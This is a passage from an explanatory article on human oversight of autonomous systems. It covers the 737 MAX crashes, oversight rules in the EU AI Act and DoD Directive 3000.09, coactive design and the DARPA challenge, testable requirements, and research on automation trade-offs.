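By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told pilots how to respond. The Ethiopian investigators' reports show that the crew used the cutoff switches. But the switches also disabled the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser. The pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand, and they could not move it at the aircraft's high speed. The flight recorder later registered electric commands from the pilots, which means that the power was back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down for the last time. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the crew could have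 recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The engines had stayed at take-off thrust, which made the aircraft faster and the wheel harder to turn.

The design did not meet the timing condition. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, long enough for a full activation to finish, and had judged the result catastrophic.

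The accidents cannot show how much each weakness contributed, but the second suggests that telling people about a system is not enough if the control that stops it also disables another control they need.

### Whether a stop button is enough

A dependable stop button is enough to prevent the worst outcomes only if the system does no harm when it stands still, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. A survey vessel that stops in a shipping lane becomes an obstacle, and one that stops upwind of rocks will drift onto them, so its supervisor needs these other forms of direction too.

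An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so if its automation is switched off, someone else has to do the work. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink note that some military aircraft are so unstable that they cannot fly if the computer fails. A stop button also doesn't shorten the first three steps of the timing condition. The distracted operator in the earlier example had a working command but sent it too late.

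A better button would put the machine into the safest state available. For the survey vessel, this might mean holding position in open water, leaving a shipping lane by the shortest route, or anchoring if the propeller has failed. The designers have to work out these responses in advance, and the vessel has to select the right one. If it selects the wrong one, the operator needs a finer control than the button.

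### When intervention does harm

A person who can change what a machine does can also make its behaviour worse. Miller warns that a human override may come too late or destabilise the system. Car makers already let automatic braking override the driver in some emergencies. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would similarly allow a military vehicle to carry out specific safety responses without the crew's permission.

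In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle*, Cummings measured what operators can add by intervening. Thirty-one people supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and the operator could accept, reject or change it. Only nine of the 31 consistently reviewed the plans when prompted, and they changed about 30 per cent of them. Cummings compared these nine operators with one who accepted every plan.

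The nine participants searched up to 30 per cent more area and found up to 50 per cent more targets. They did not improve target tracking, which the software already did well, or destroy more hostile targets. The comparison leaves out the other 22 participants, who performed worse, so it doesn't show how much an average supervisor adds. In earlier research that Cummings cites, operators who refused to work with the automation could lower the whole system's performance and increase their own workload.

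These results support giving people control over the parts of a task where their judgement helps. In Cummings's interface, operators could direct the search but could not steer individual vehicles. They could also test a change before ordering it by adding a task to the plan and seeing what the vehicles could then do. If there was not enough time or fuel, the software put the task back.

Operators' skill matters too. A study of remote ship monitoring that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed found that experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions, even with several alarms sounding.

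## Turning the three properties into requirements that can be tested

Lawmakers and armed forces already require human control of some autonomous systems, but mostly in terms too general for an engineer to test, such as "effective" oversight or "appropriate" judgment. A testable requirement specifies who must be able to see, anticipate or change what, how quickly, and how often they may fail.

### What the rules demand

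Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight, the duty to have people monitor a system and intervene in it. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Developers must enable the overseers to do five things:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Property |
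| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Observability |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | None; this concerns the overseer's own judgement |
| Interpret its output correctly | Observability |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Directability |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Directability |

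Predictability is not on the list, but overseers must be able to detect "unexpected performance", which they can do only if they know roughly what to expect.

The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Developers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The article doesn't specify how quickly a stop must work or what share of anomalies an overseer must catch. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

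Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that have their own safety laws, partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late. Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment also took machinery, which includes many robots, out of the full high-risk regime. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must write the equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead.

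The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapon systems, which must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must give "transparent feedback on system status", make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules cover observability and directability.

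For predictability, the directive requires tests that give enough confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. A commander can plan around these limits without foreseeing everything the weapon will do.

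The directive does not define how much judgment is appropriate or how quickly an operator must be able to switch a function off. It assigns officials to oversee the writing of "concrete, testable requirements". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt. The exemption seems to cover missile defences such as Patriot, whose crews had about 15 seconds to veto a launch. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for allowing waivers of the senior reviews and leaving key terms ambiguous.

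The wording may soon change, if it has not already. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed it. Other militaries use similarly broad terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

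Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of these weapons. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. Control requires directability, and the limits make a weapon's effects easier to predict. The drafts did not specify how much control a given context needs.

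The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. In 2023 an IMO working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. This requires directability and implies observability, because a master ashore has to know when to intervene. The IMO's 2025 timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032. The code sets goals for the ship and lets designers choose the equipment.

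### Adapting general requirements

McDermott and colleagues wrote their guide for MITRE because developers rarely used the published advice on teamwork between people and machines. They turned that advice into general requirements under ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability, and described a method for adapting the requirements to a particular system.

Designers first interview people who do the work, for about 90 minutes each. The guide recommends at least three to five people per role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. The questions cover how people anticipate events, notice anomalies and improvise. Designers then sort the answers by theme and rewrite the general requirements to fit. If several survey operators said that a vessel giving way looks like a vessel with a fouled propeller, the requirement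 to show "what the automation is doing" would become a requirement to show which of the two is happening.

### Coactive design step by step

Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design, a method that derives requirements from how people and machines rely on each other. They define a capacity as everything a person or machine needs to do a task competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as time or battery charge. Reliance is unavoidable when one party lacks a capacity, but it can also be optional, as when a partner who could manage alone does better with a warning or a second opinion.

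The designers fill in an interdependence analysis table and work from it:

1. Break the task down into subtasks.
2. List the capacities that each subtask needs, such as sensing an object, interpreting it or moving it.
3. List the possible arrangements of the team. In each one, somebody performs the subtask and the others may support them.
4. Rate everyone's ability to perform or support, using four colours.
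5. Choose which of the possible relationships to support.
6. For each chosen relationship, work out who must observe, predict or direct what.
7. Build something that meets those requirements, then check how it affects the rest of the table.

The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
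| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Can provide help that the performer needs |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds is rated orange for lifting a heavier box. A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is rated yellow, and so is a person who could help it do so.

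In the mug example, the robot recognises mugs fairly well and a person is slightly better. A designer using the table might therefore have the robot try to recognise the mug and the person check the result. The usual approach of giving each subtask to whoever does it best would miss this option, because it would assign recognition to the person alone.

The ratings are the designers' estimates, and they change as the design develops. For example, a remote operator is rated red for spotting an object until someone builds a video link. The seventh step is necessary because a new mechanism can also remove help the team relied on.

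### Fong's obstacle

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with Terrence Fong's robot, which asked its operator whether it could drive through an obstacle. The robot could avoid obstacles by itself but was not completely reliable at judging which ones it could drive through. Here is a simplified table, assuming that the operator is far away and cannot steer:

| Capacity | Robot performs | Human supports |
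| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the obstacle | Green | Red |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive through it or around it | Green | Red |

The middle row offers an optional relationship in which the operator helps the robot judge. If the designer decides to support it, three requirements follow:

- Observability: the operator must be able to see the obstacle, because nobody can judge it otherwise.
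- Predictability: the operator must be able to rely on the robot to ask before it drives on.
- Directability: the operator's answer must change what the robot does.

Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain. Johnson and colleagues consider this sufficient, although other designs could have met the requirements too.

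The design depends on the robot detecting its own uncertainty. If it classifies a rock as tall grass with high confidence, it drives on without asking the operator. A test of the finished robot would therefore have to count confident mistakes as well as the operator's wrong answers.

### The DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge

In 2013 Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a software competition run by DARPA. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris, attach a hose to a tap and turn a valve, and drive a car along a road with obstacles.

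DARPA prepared five versions of each task and kept the details secret until the competition. Teams had up to 30 minutes for each attempt, and the network added a delay of at least half a second. In ranking the teams, DARPA considered the number of tasks completed, the time taken and the amount of data sent. DARPA limited the data to encourage autonomous solutions, but the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) accepted a penalty so that its operator could stay involved.

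Twenty-six teams qualified. IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34.

For picking up the hose, the team's table led to four different decisions:

| Capacity | Robot | Operator | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance while walking | Essential | Could contribute little because of the delay | Put a lot of work into the walking software |
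| Recognise the hose | Unable | Easy | Leave it to the operator |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Check the grasp | Unable | Possible with a good view | Build a view from any angle |

The robot's hand blocked its camera's view of the hose, so the operator couldn't use the camera to check the grasp. The team therefore built a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any side. The operator placed a virtual hose in the model to show the robot where the real one was. If the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen. The operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

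A virtual arm gave the operator all three properties. The operator dragged it to where the real hand should go, and the software calculated the joint positions before the real arm moved. The virtual arm turned green if the real arm could reach the position and red if it could not. The operator could therefore see the arm's limits, predict the result of a command and control the arm more easily than by setting each joint separately. The operator used the virtual arm for 99 per cent of arm commands in the five hose runs. For the other 1 per cent, the operator set individual joints, and three of the five runs would have failed without that option.

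### The script that needed an operator

The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. They recorded a successful attempt as a script and had the robot play it back, but the script kept failing. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator could no longer check it during automatic playback.

In the second version, the operator could step through the script and see each action before it happened. The operator could now notice a bad grasp, but still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The third version let the operator change an action, repeat it or skip it.

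In the competition, the team used an average of ten scripts per hose run, or 50 in all. Half ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused scripts nine times per run to check them and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures by trying again, making adjustments or using another method.

### What one win can show

IHMC's win shows that a team could keep its operator closely involved and still beat 25 others under rules that penalised communication. We can't tell from it how much coactive design contributed, because the teams had different programmers, operators and walking software, and no second IHMC team competed without the method. Johnson and colleagues were also judging their own method, and they accept that a creative designer could have invented the same mechanisms without it.

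Johnson and colleagues attribute IHMC's lead to recovering from trouble. The lead did not come from falling less, since IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. In one driving run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position, so the automatic method of selecting reverse failed. The operator could see why and engaged reverse another way.

The script provides better evidence about the three properties, because the team and the robot stayed the same while the design changed. The operator needed to be able to change the actions as well as see and anticipate them. But Johnson and colleagues give no failure rates for the first two versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They had compared designs more directly in an earlier experiment with a simulated task called Blocks World.

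### Writing a requirement with a pass mark

A coactive design table shows who must observe, predict or direct what, but not how well. Suppose a survey vessel's radar sometimes misses small boats, and the operator ashore can often spot them on camera. Both are yellow, so the designers decide that the operator should help. They could then write these requirements:

| Property | Requirement | Pass mark |
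| --- | --- | --- |
| Observability | A trained operator can tell from the console, within 30 seconds, why a vessel has slowed | 90% of cases |
| Predictability | In winds below 20 knots, the operator can tell to within 100 metres where a vessel will be in ten minutes | 90% of cases |
| Directability | An operator who is busy with another vessel can turn this one clear of an undetected boat within 180 seconds | 95% of cases |

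The numerical limits should be based on the system's task and surroundings. For example, the 180-second limit is the time the survey vessel had before it would hit the anchored fishing boat. A faster vessel or a more crowded harbour would need a stricter limit.

### Testing observability with questions

Testers can check observability by asking operators about the current state of the system. In a well-known version that Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, the tester pauses a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In another version, the screens stay on and the tester times the answers.

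Questioning operators with the screens blanked measures what they already knew, which is situation awareness. Questioning them with the screens on measures how easily they can get the answer from the display, which is closer to observability. Using both methods helps locate a fault in the design. If operators can explain a slowdown correctly only with the screens on, the console contains the answer but does not draw attention to it. The autopilot that turned the control wheel in Norman's fuel leak example had this weakness.

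The scores need a correction for guessing. If a question has four possible answers, a person who knows nothing will get about a quarter right. Suppose operators choose the right cause 40 per cent of the time. If those who do not know guess evenly, the share who really knew is:

(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

Only a fifth of the answers reflect knowledge. Questions can also teach people what to watch, so testers should vary them and include some runs without questions.

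### Testing predictability with forecasts

To test predictability, the tester pauses the simulation, asks the operator what the machine will do next, and then resumes the simulation. For the survey vessel, the operator would mark on the chart where they expect the vessel to be in ten minutes, and the tester would measure the distance between that mark and the vessel's actual position at that time.

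A high score can mean very little if the machine usually does the same thing. Suppose a vessel continues straight ahead after 90 of 100 pauses. Someone who always answers "straight ahead" is right 90 times. An operator who is right 93 times has gained only three of the ten points that were available:

(93 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0.30

The test should therefore include enough turns, stops and faults to show whether operators can predict them. Testers can also ask operators how confident they are in their forecasts. Operators who are 90 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time are likely to rely on the vessel when they should be checking it.

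The people tested should include everyone who has to plan around the machine, such as the skippers of fishing boats. The designers have to repeat the test after every software update.

### Timing a successful correction

To test directability, the tester introduces a problem and measures the time until the machine is safe again. Measuring only the time until the operator gives a command can be misleading. By that measure, the Ethiopian Airlines crew would have succeeded when they used the cutoff switches, even though the plane later crashed.

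An average can also hide corrections that take too long. If nine corrections take 100 seconds and the tenth takes 250, the average is 115, below the 180-second limit, but the tenth vessel has hit the boat. Testers should count how many corrections finish within the limit and examine the slow ones. A run in which the operator never succeeds has no finishing time to average, and leaving it out would make the design look better than it is.

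Proving a high success rate takes many trials. If a design really succeeded only 95 per cent of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be:

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

Testers need 59 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is above 95 per cent. The trials have to include different operators and several kinds of problem, and they have to resemble real work, because operators who know that a fishing boat is about to appear will find it faster than operators near the end of a quiet shift.

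The total time depends on all three properties, so a failed test does not show which one to improve. Testers could help show this by recording when the operator first looked at the vessel, named the problem, sent a command and saw the vessel turn. If most of the delay comes before the first look, a faster rudder will not fix it.

### Enough disclosure

Johnson and colleagues ask for sufficient observability, predictability and directability because each one serves a particular relationship. Fong's operator needed a picture of the obstacle to judge whether the robot could drive through it. Displaying the temperature of the robot's motors would not have helped, and might have made the picture harder to notice.

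Disclosure also has drawbacks. In the DARPA challenge, sending more data lowered a team's ranking. On a console, every extra reading takes up space and some of the operator's attention. Designers can reduce these drawbacks by using one signal for several purposes. For example, a regular progress report can show both that a vessel is still working and when it has finished.

Accident investigators need much more detail than the operator did at the time. Directive 3000.09 allows for this difference by requiring clear status feedback for operators and, separately, technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit. A survey vessel could record all 400 of its variables for investigators while showing the operator only a few.

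To find out whether an item is necessary, designers can remove it from the main display and repeat the tests. If operators still answer the questions, make accurate forecasts and correct problems in time, the item can move to a secondary page. Deleting it altogether is riskier, because a small set of trials may not include the rare fault for which the item is essential. IHMC's operator rarely set the robot's joints one by one, so a designer who looked only at frequency of use might have removed that control.

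## Whether more autonomy makes a system harder to control

Designers who want to relieve a supervisor usually give the machine more autonomy. Many researchers think this also makes the machine harder to control. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. As a machine becomes more autonomous, it makes decisions that its supervisor used to make.
2. The supervisor does not see these decisions unless the machine reports them.
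3. Reading and judging the reports takes attention.
4. A supervisor who gives the reports that attention gets some of the old workload back, and one who does not loses some control.

Each premise is only partly true. The claim that decisions move into the machine applies more to self-directedness than to self-sufficiency. A survey vessel with a stronger motor needs less help, but it doesn't take over any of the operator's decisions. Computers also make some decisions that nobody ashore ever made, such as the small rudder corrections that keep a vessel on its line.

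People can sometimes see what a system has decided without the system reporting it. If a vessel chooses the order in which it runs its lines, its track on the chart shows that order. People can also foresee a decision that follows a simple rule. The troublesome decisions are those with no visible effect until it is too late to intervene, such as a radar program's decision to ignore a faint echo.

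The cost of reports depends on how quickly a person can judge them. Suppose the operator makes 30 routing decisions an hour for the fleet, at 40 seconds each. The vessels then take over these decisions, and the operator spends eight seconds reading about each one:

30 × 40 = 1,200 seconds = 20 minutes

30 × 8 = 240 seconds = 4 minutes

The operator saves 16 minutes and still knows about every decision. But if it takes 40 seconds with the chart to tell whether a route is safe, checking every route takes the full 20 minutes again. An operator who spends only eight seconds on each will know which routes the vessels chose but not whether they are safe. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect autonomy to make control somewhat harder, but how much harder depends on the design and the task.

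### The Blocks World experiment

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested whether more autonomy can harm a team even when the machine makes no mistakes. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A student and a software agent each moved a figure through nine rooms to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. They could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

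Every student played once at each of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the student ordered | What the agent decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | The whole task | Which room to search, which colour to handle, and whether to look for a block or deliver one |

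The agent remembered everything it had seen and made no errors, so trusting it too much could not cause problems for students. It reported when it had finished a task and gave no other information.

Johnson and colleagues expected the burden of managing the agent to fall as its autonomy rose. They also expected opacity to rise, meaning that the students would find it harder to track what the agent was doing and about to do. They predicted that at some point the opacity would outweigh the lighter burden, and the team would perform worse.

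The students' rankings of the four levels confirmed both trends. Dividing the published test statistics by their largest possible value, 24 × 3 = 72, gives a measure of how closely the students agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

burden: 34.2 / 72 = 0.48

opacity: 49.7 / 72 = 0.69

They agreed more closely that the agent became harder to follow than that it became less demanding.

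When asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent of the students chose the third level and 17 per cent the fourth. They also preferred the third level for another game. Some said they could anticipate the agent at that level, and one reason given was "automatic, but still have control".

Completion times were less conclusive. Teams took longer on average at the fourth level than at the third, but the differences between the levels were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical piece of duplicated work wasted about 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues add that for 83 per cent of the students, the fourth level was not the fastest. This is weak evidence, because the figure would be about 75 per cent even if the level made no difference.

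The errors are more informative. The agent got in the student's way at room doors far more often at the fourth level than at any other level. The two also wasted time there carrying blocks of the same colour, which hardly ever happened at the lower levels, where the student chose the colours for both. Teams lost ten blocks, five of them at the fourth level and three at the first, but ten is too few to support a conclusion.

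The experiment shows that a machine can do its own job perfectly and still work poorly with a person. But the researchers deliberately limited the exchange of information to completion reports. An agent that announced "fetching the red block from room four" might have prevented much of the duplicated work while taking up little attention. The fourth level also took away the student's detailed commands, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from seeing less rather than from having less control.

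*RT4T* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues) describes a follow-up in which 12 people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 per cent of their communication was about where the blocks were and how the work was going, although they could have finished the task without any of it. When the required order of colours was simple, they talked mostly about locations and who should do what. As it became more complicated, they talked mostly about progress. This suggests that an agent should report such information too, with more progress updates as the task becomes more complicated. However, the researchers did not retest the four levels with an agent that sent these reports, so the follow-up cannot show whether better reporting would have made the fourth level the best.

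### The ironies of automation and the automation conundrum

The agent in Blocks World never needed a person to take over, but most real machines sometimes do. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but the designers' own errors also cause problems. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to watch for rare failures and then take over in unusual conditions, using skills that have faded because the machine normally does the work.

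Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog on software operations, similarly complains that designers of computer systems seldom consider how well people can do the tasks left to them, and that people have to keep up with the pace set by the automated part.

The leftover work can also come at a bad time. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* gives an example from Earl Wiener, who called such automation "clumsy". The flight management computer saves pilots work in cruise, when they have time to spare, but if air traffic control changes the runway during the last minutes of a descent, they have to reprogram it just when they are busiest.

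Bainbridge's ironies of automation concern the work that automation leaves to the human supervisor. Endsley's automation conundrum is that the supervisor becomes less able to take over as the machine improves.

A numerical example shows when this matters. Suppose a survey vessel gets into trouble on 20 lines in 1,000, and the operator rescues it 90 per cent of the time. A new version gets into trouble on only five, but the operator now has less practice and looks at it less often, and rescues it only half the time. The number of lines lost is:

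old version: 20 × (1 − 0.90) = 2

new version: 5 × (1 − 0.50) = 2.5

The more reliable vessel loses more lines. If the operator's rescue rate fell only from 90 to 70 per cent, the vessel would lose 1.5 lines, and the new version would be an improvement even though the operator had become worse at controlling it. A system can therefore become safer while becoming harder to control. Designers go wrong if they improve the machine and assume that the rescue rate will stay at 90 per cent.

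Whether more autonomy makes a system harder to control depends largely on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. Highly automated driving lets drivers look away from the road, whereas adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, still requires them to watch it.

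### The lumberjack effect

To see how general the trade-off is, researchers need a way to compare very different machines. The article on adaptive automation describes a common model with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. The THAAD missile-defence system, for example, automates much of the first three stages but leaves a person in control of carrying out the action. A machine has a higher degree of automation (DOA) if it does more within a stage or takes over a later stage.

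In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014, which covered 18 experiments. They named the lumberjack effect after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Under this effect, a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

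Because the experiments used different tasks and measures, the researchers converted the results into ranks. They then calculated how consistently each outcome rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take over | −0.34 |
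| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | −0.24 |

The averages fit the predicted trade-off, but results varied between studies. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that compared the two, the correlation for performance after a takeover was −0.90, but this is weak evidence because only two of the six seem to have measured that outcome. The direction agrees with Rovira's battlefield experiment, and both suggest that performance suffers more when a machine makes people's decisions than when it organises their information.

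### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex work. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four experiments used anyone else, and one of those used military personnel working outside their specialism. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that the degree of automation affected it.

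In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies conducted in nuclear power plant simulators. In one, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it deal with failures. The researchers searched the performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of events. They picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine, and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

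Another of the four studies casts doubt on the scale itself. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from how often and how long the automatic devices were active. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios.

The other two studies varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures.

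In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, a study of licensed crews, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The rise barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). They found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

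Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working. A tool for managing faults might well help people manage them better as long as the tool itself works. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to make the tool give wrong advice or stop working.

They also question the measure of situation awareness, which relied on asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, and it could not compare normal operation with failure because it did not measure routine performance.

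Operators reported more difficulty staying involved as the degree of automation increased, which supports Wickens and colleagues. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this result little weight because they found no change in performance, but Wickens and colleagues consider such reports the most relevant measure. Self-ratings of awareness are unreliable, but eight crews are too few to show that performance was unaffected.

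The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform, and they use three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow ones. Under a narrow definition, the automation on the Boeing 737 MAX did not fail, because MCAS responded to the faulty sensor reading as programmed.

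*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) considers the same problem from the pilot's side. It argues that the main task of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but still causes a safety event. On this view, a higher degree of automation causes harm mainly because the display leaves out some of this information.

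They also disagree about how far laboratory results carry over to professional work. Jamieson and Skraaning think that experts in complex plants differ too much from students for the model to be useful to designers. Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and did find a trade-off. With more automation, operators performed well and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness fell. The trade-off can therefore occur in nuclear work too, and researchers still need experiments in which professionals face a failure of the automation they rely on.

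### Adaptive and adaptable automation

A machine's autonomy can also change while it works. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own level of autonomy, whereas in adaptable automation its user decides when to change it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise a trade-off that Miller and Parasuraman described, in which people find adaptive automation harder to predict, but adaptable automation adds to the user's workload.

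Suppose an operator is supervising four survey vessels, and one gets weed around its propeller, leaving the operator no time for the other three. An adaptive system might detect this and let those three choose their own way around other boats. The operator gets help without having to ask, but may later be startled when a vessel turns without the approval it would have waited for an hour earlier. With an adaptable system, the operator chooses which vessels can turn freely and so knows which they are, but has to make that choice during the emergency.

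Several experiments favour adaptive automation. Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a program that recommended descent paths. Judging by the controllers' pupils and heart rates, their workload was lower when the program came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic.

In a 2007 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people supervised a drone and a ground robot while answering messages and watching a map for changes. They identified the drone's targets either by hand, with software that came on at a fixed point in the mission, or with software that came on only if they had missed more than half the changes on the map. Both kinds of software lowered their workload and improved their awareness. People noticed the most changes when the software came on based on their performance.

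These results do not settle the worry about unpredictability, because the measures that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe cover workload and awareness of the battlefield, but not whether people could tell when the software would switch on. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that users might be unable to predict adaptive systems. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo answer that several simulations suggest otherwise, but accept that the result may not hold in practice.

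The evidence for adaptable automation is thinner. It includes the RoboFlag experiments, in which the benefit of flexible plays came with slightly more workload. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this evidence preliminary and say researchers still need to test whether the benefit holds under high workload and stress. These experiments tested the two approaches separately, so they cannot show which is better.

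Designers can reduce both drawbacks by letting the user set the conditions for a change beforehand. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for US Army helicopters that has passed simulator and flight tests, lets its users do this before a mission. The operator of the survey fleet could decide in the morning that vessels may turn without approval whenever a request has gone unanswered for 30 seconds. The operator would then know the rule and not have to think about it in an emergency. But the rule helps only in situations somebody has foreseen.

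The software could also ask permission before it takes over a task, or announce the change and allow a veto. Either way, it must first detect that the person needs help. Detecting this from the person's performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which can be too slow when a vessel is three minutes from hitting a fishing boat.

### High automation and high control

So far, the argument has treated autonomy and human control as opposite ends of one scale. In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed two scales instead, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control the person has. His examples include the following:

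| | Low automation | High automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High human control | Bicycle | Digital camera |
| Low human control | Mousetrap | Airbag |

A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, sees a preview and can retake the picture. Most people have more control over the result this way, even though they don't set the aperture, because they get closer to the picture they want than they would with a fully manual camera.

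The camera shows that automation does not have to reduce control, but it is an easy case. A photographer can judge a picture at a glance, no danger develops while they think, and they can easily delete a bad picture. An airbag has to inflate before a person could decide anything, so no interface could give its user control at that moment. Shneiderman's scheme gives designers a goal, but they have to find out for each task whether they can achieve it.

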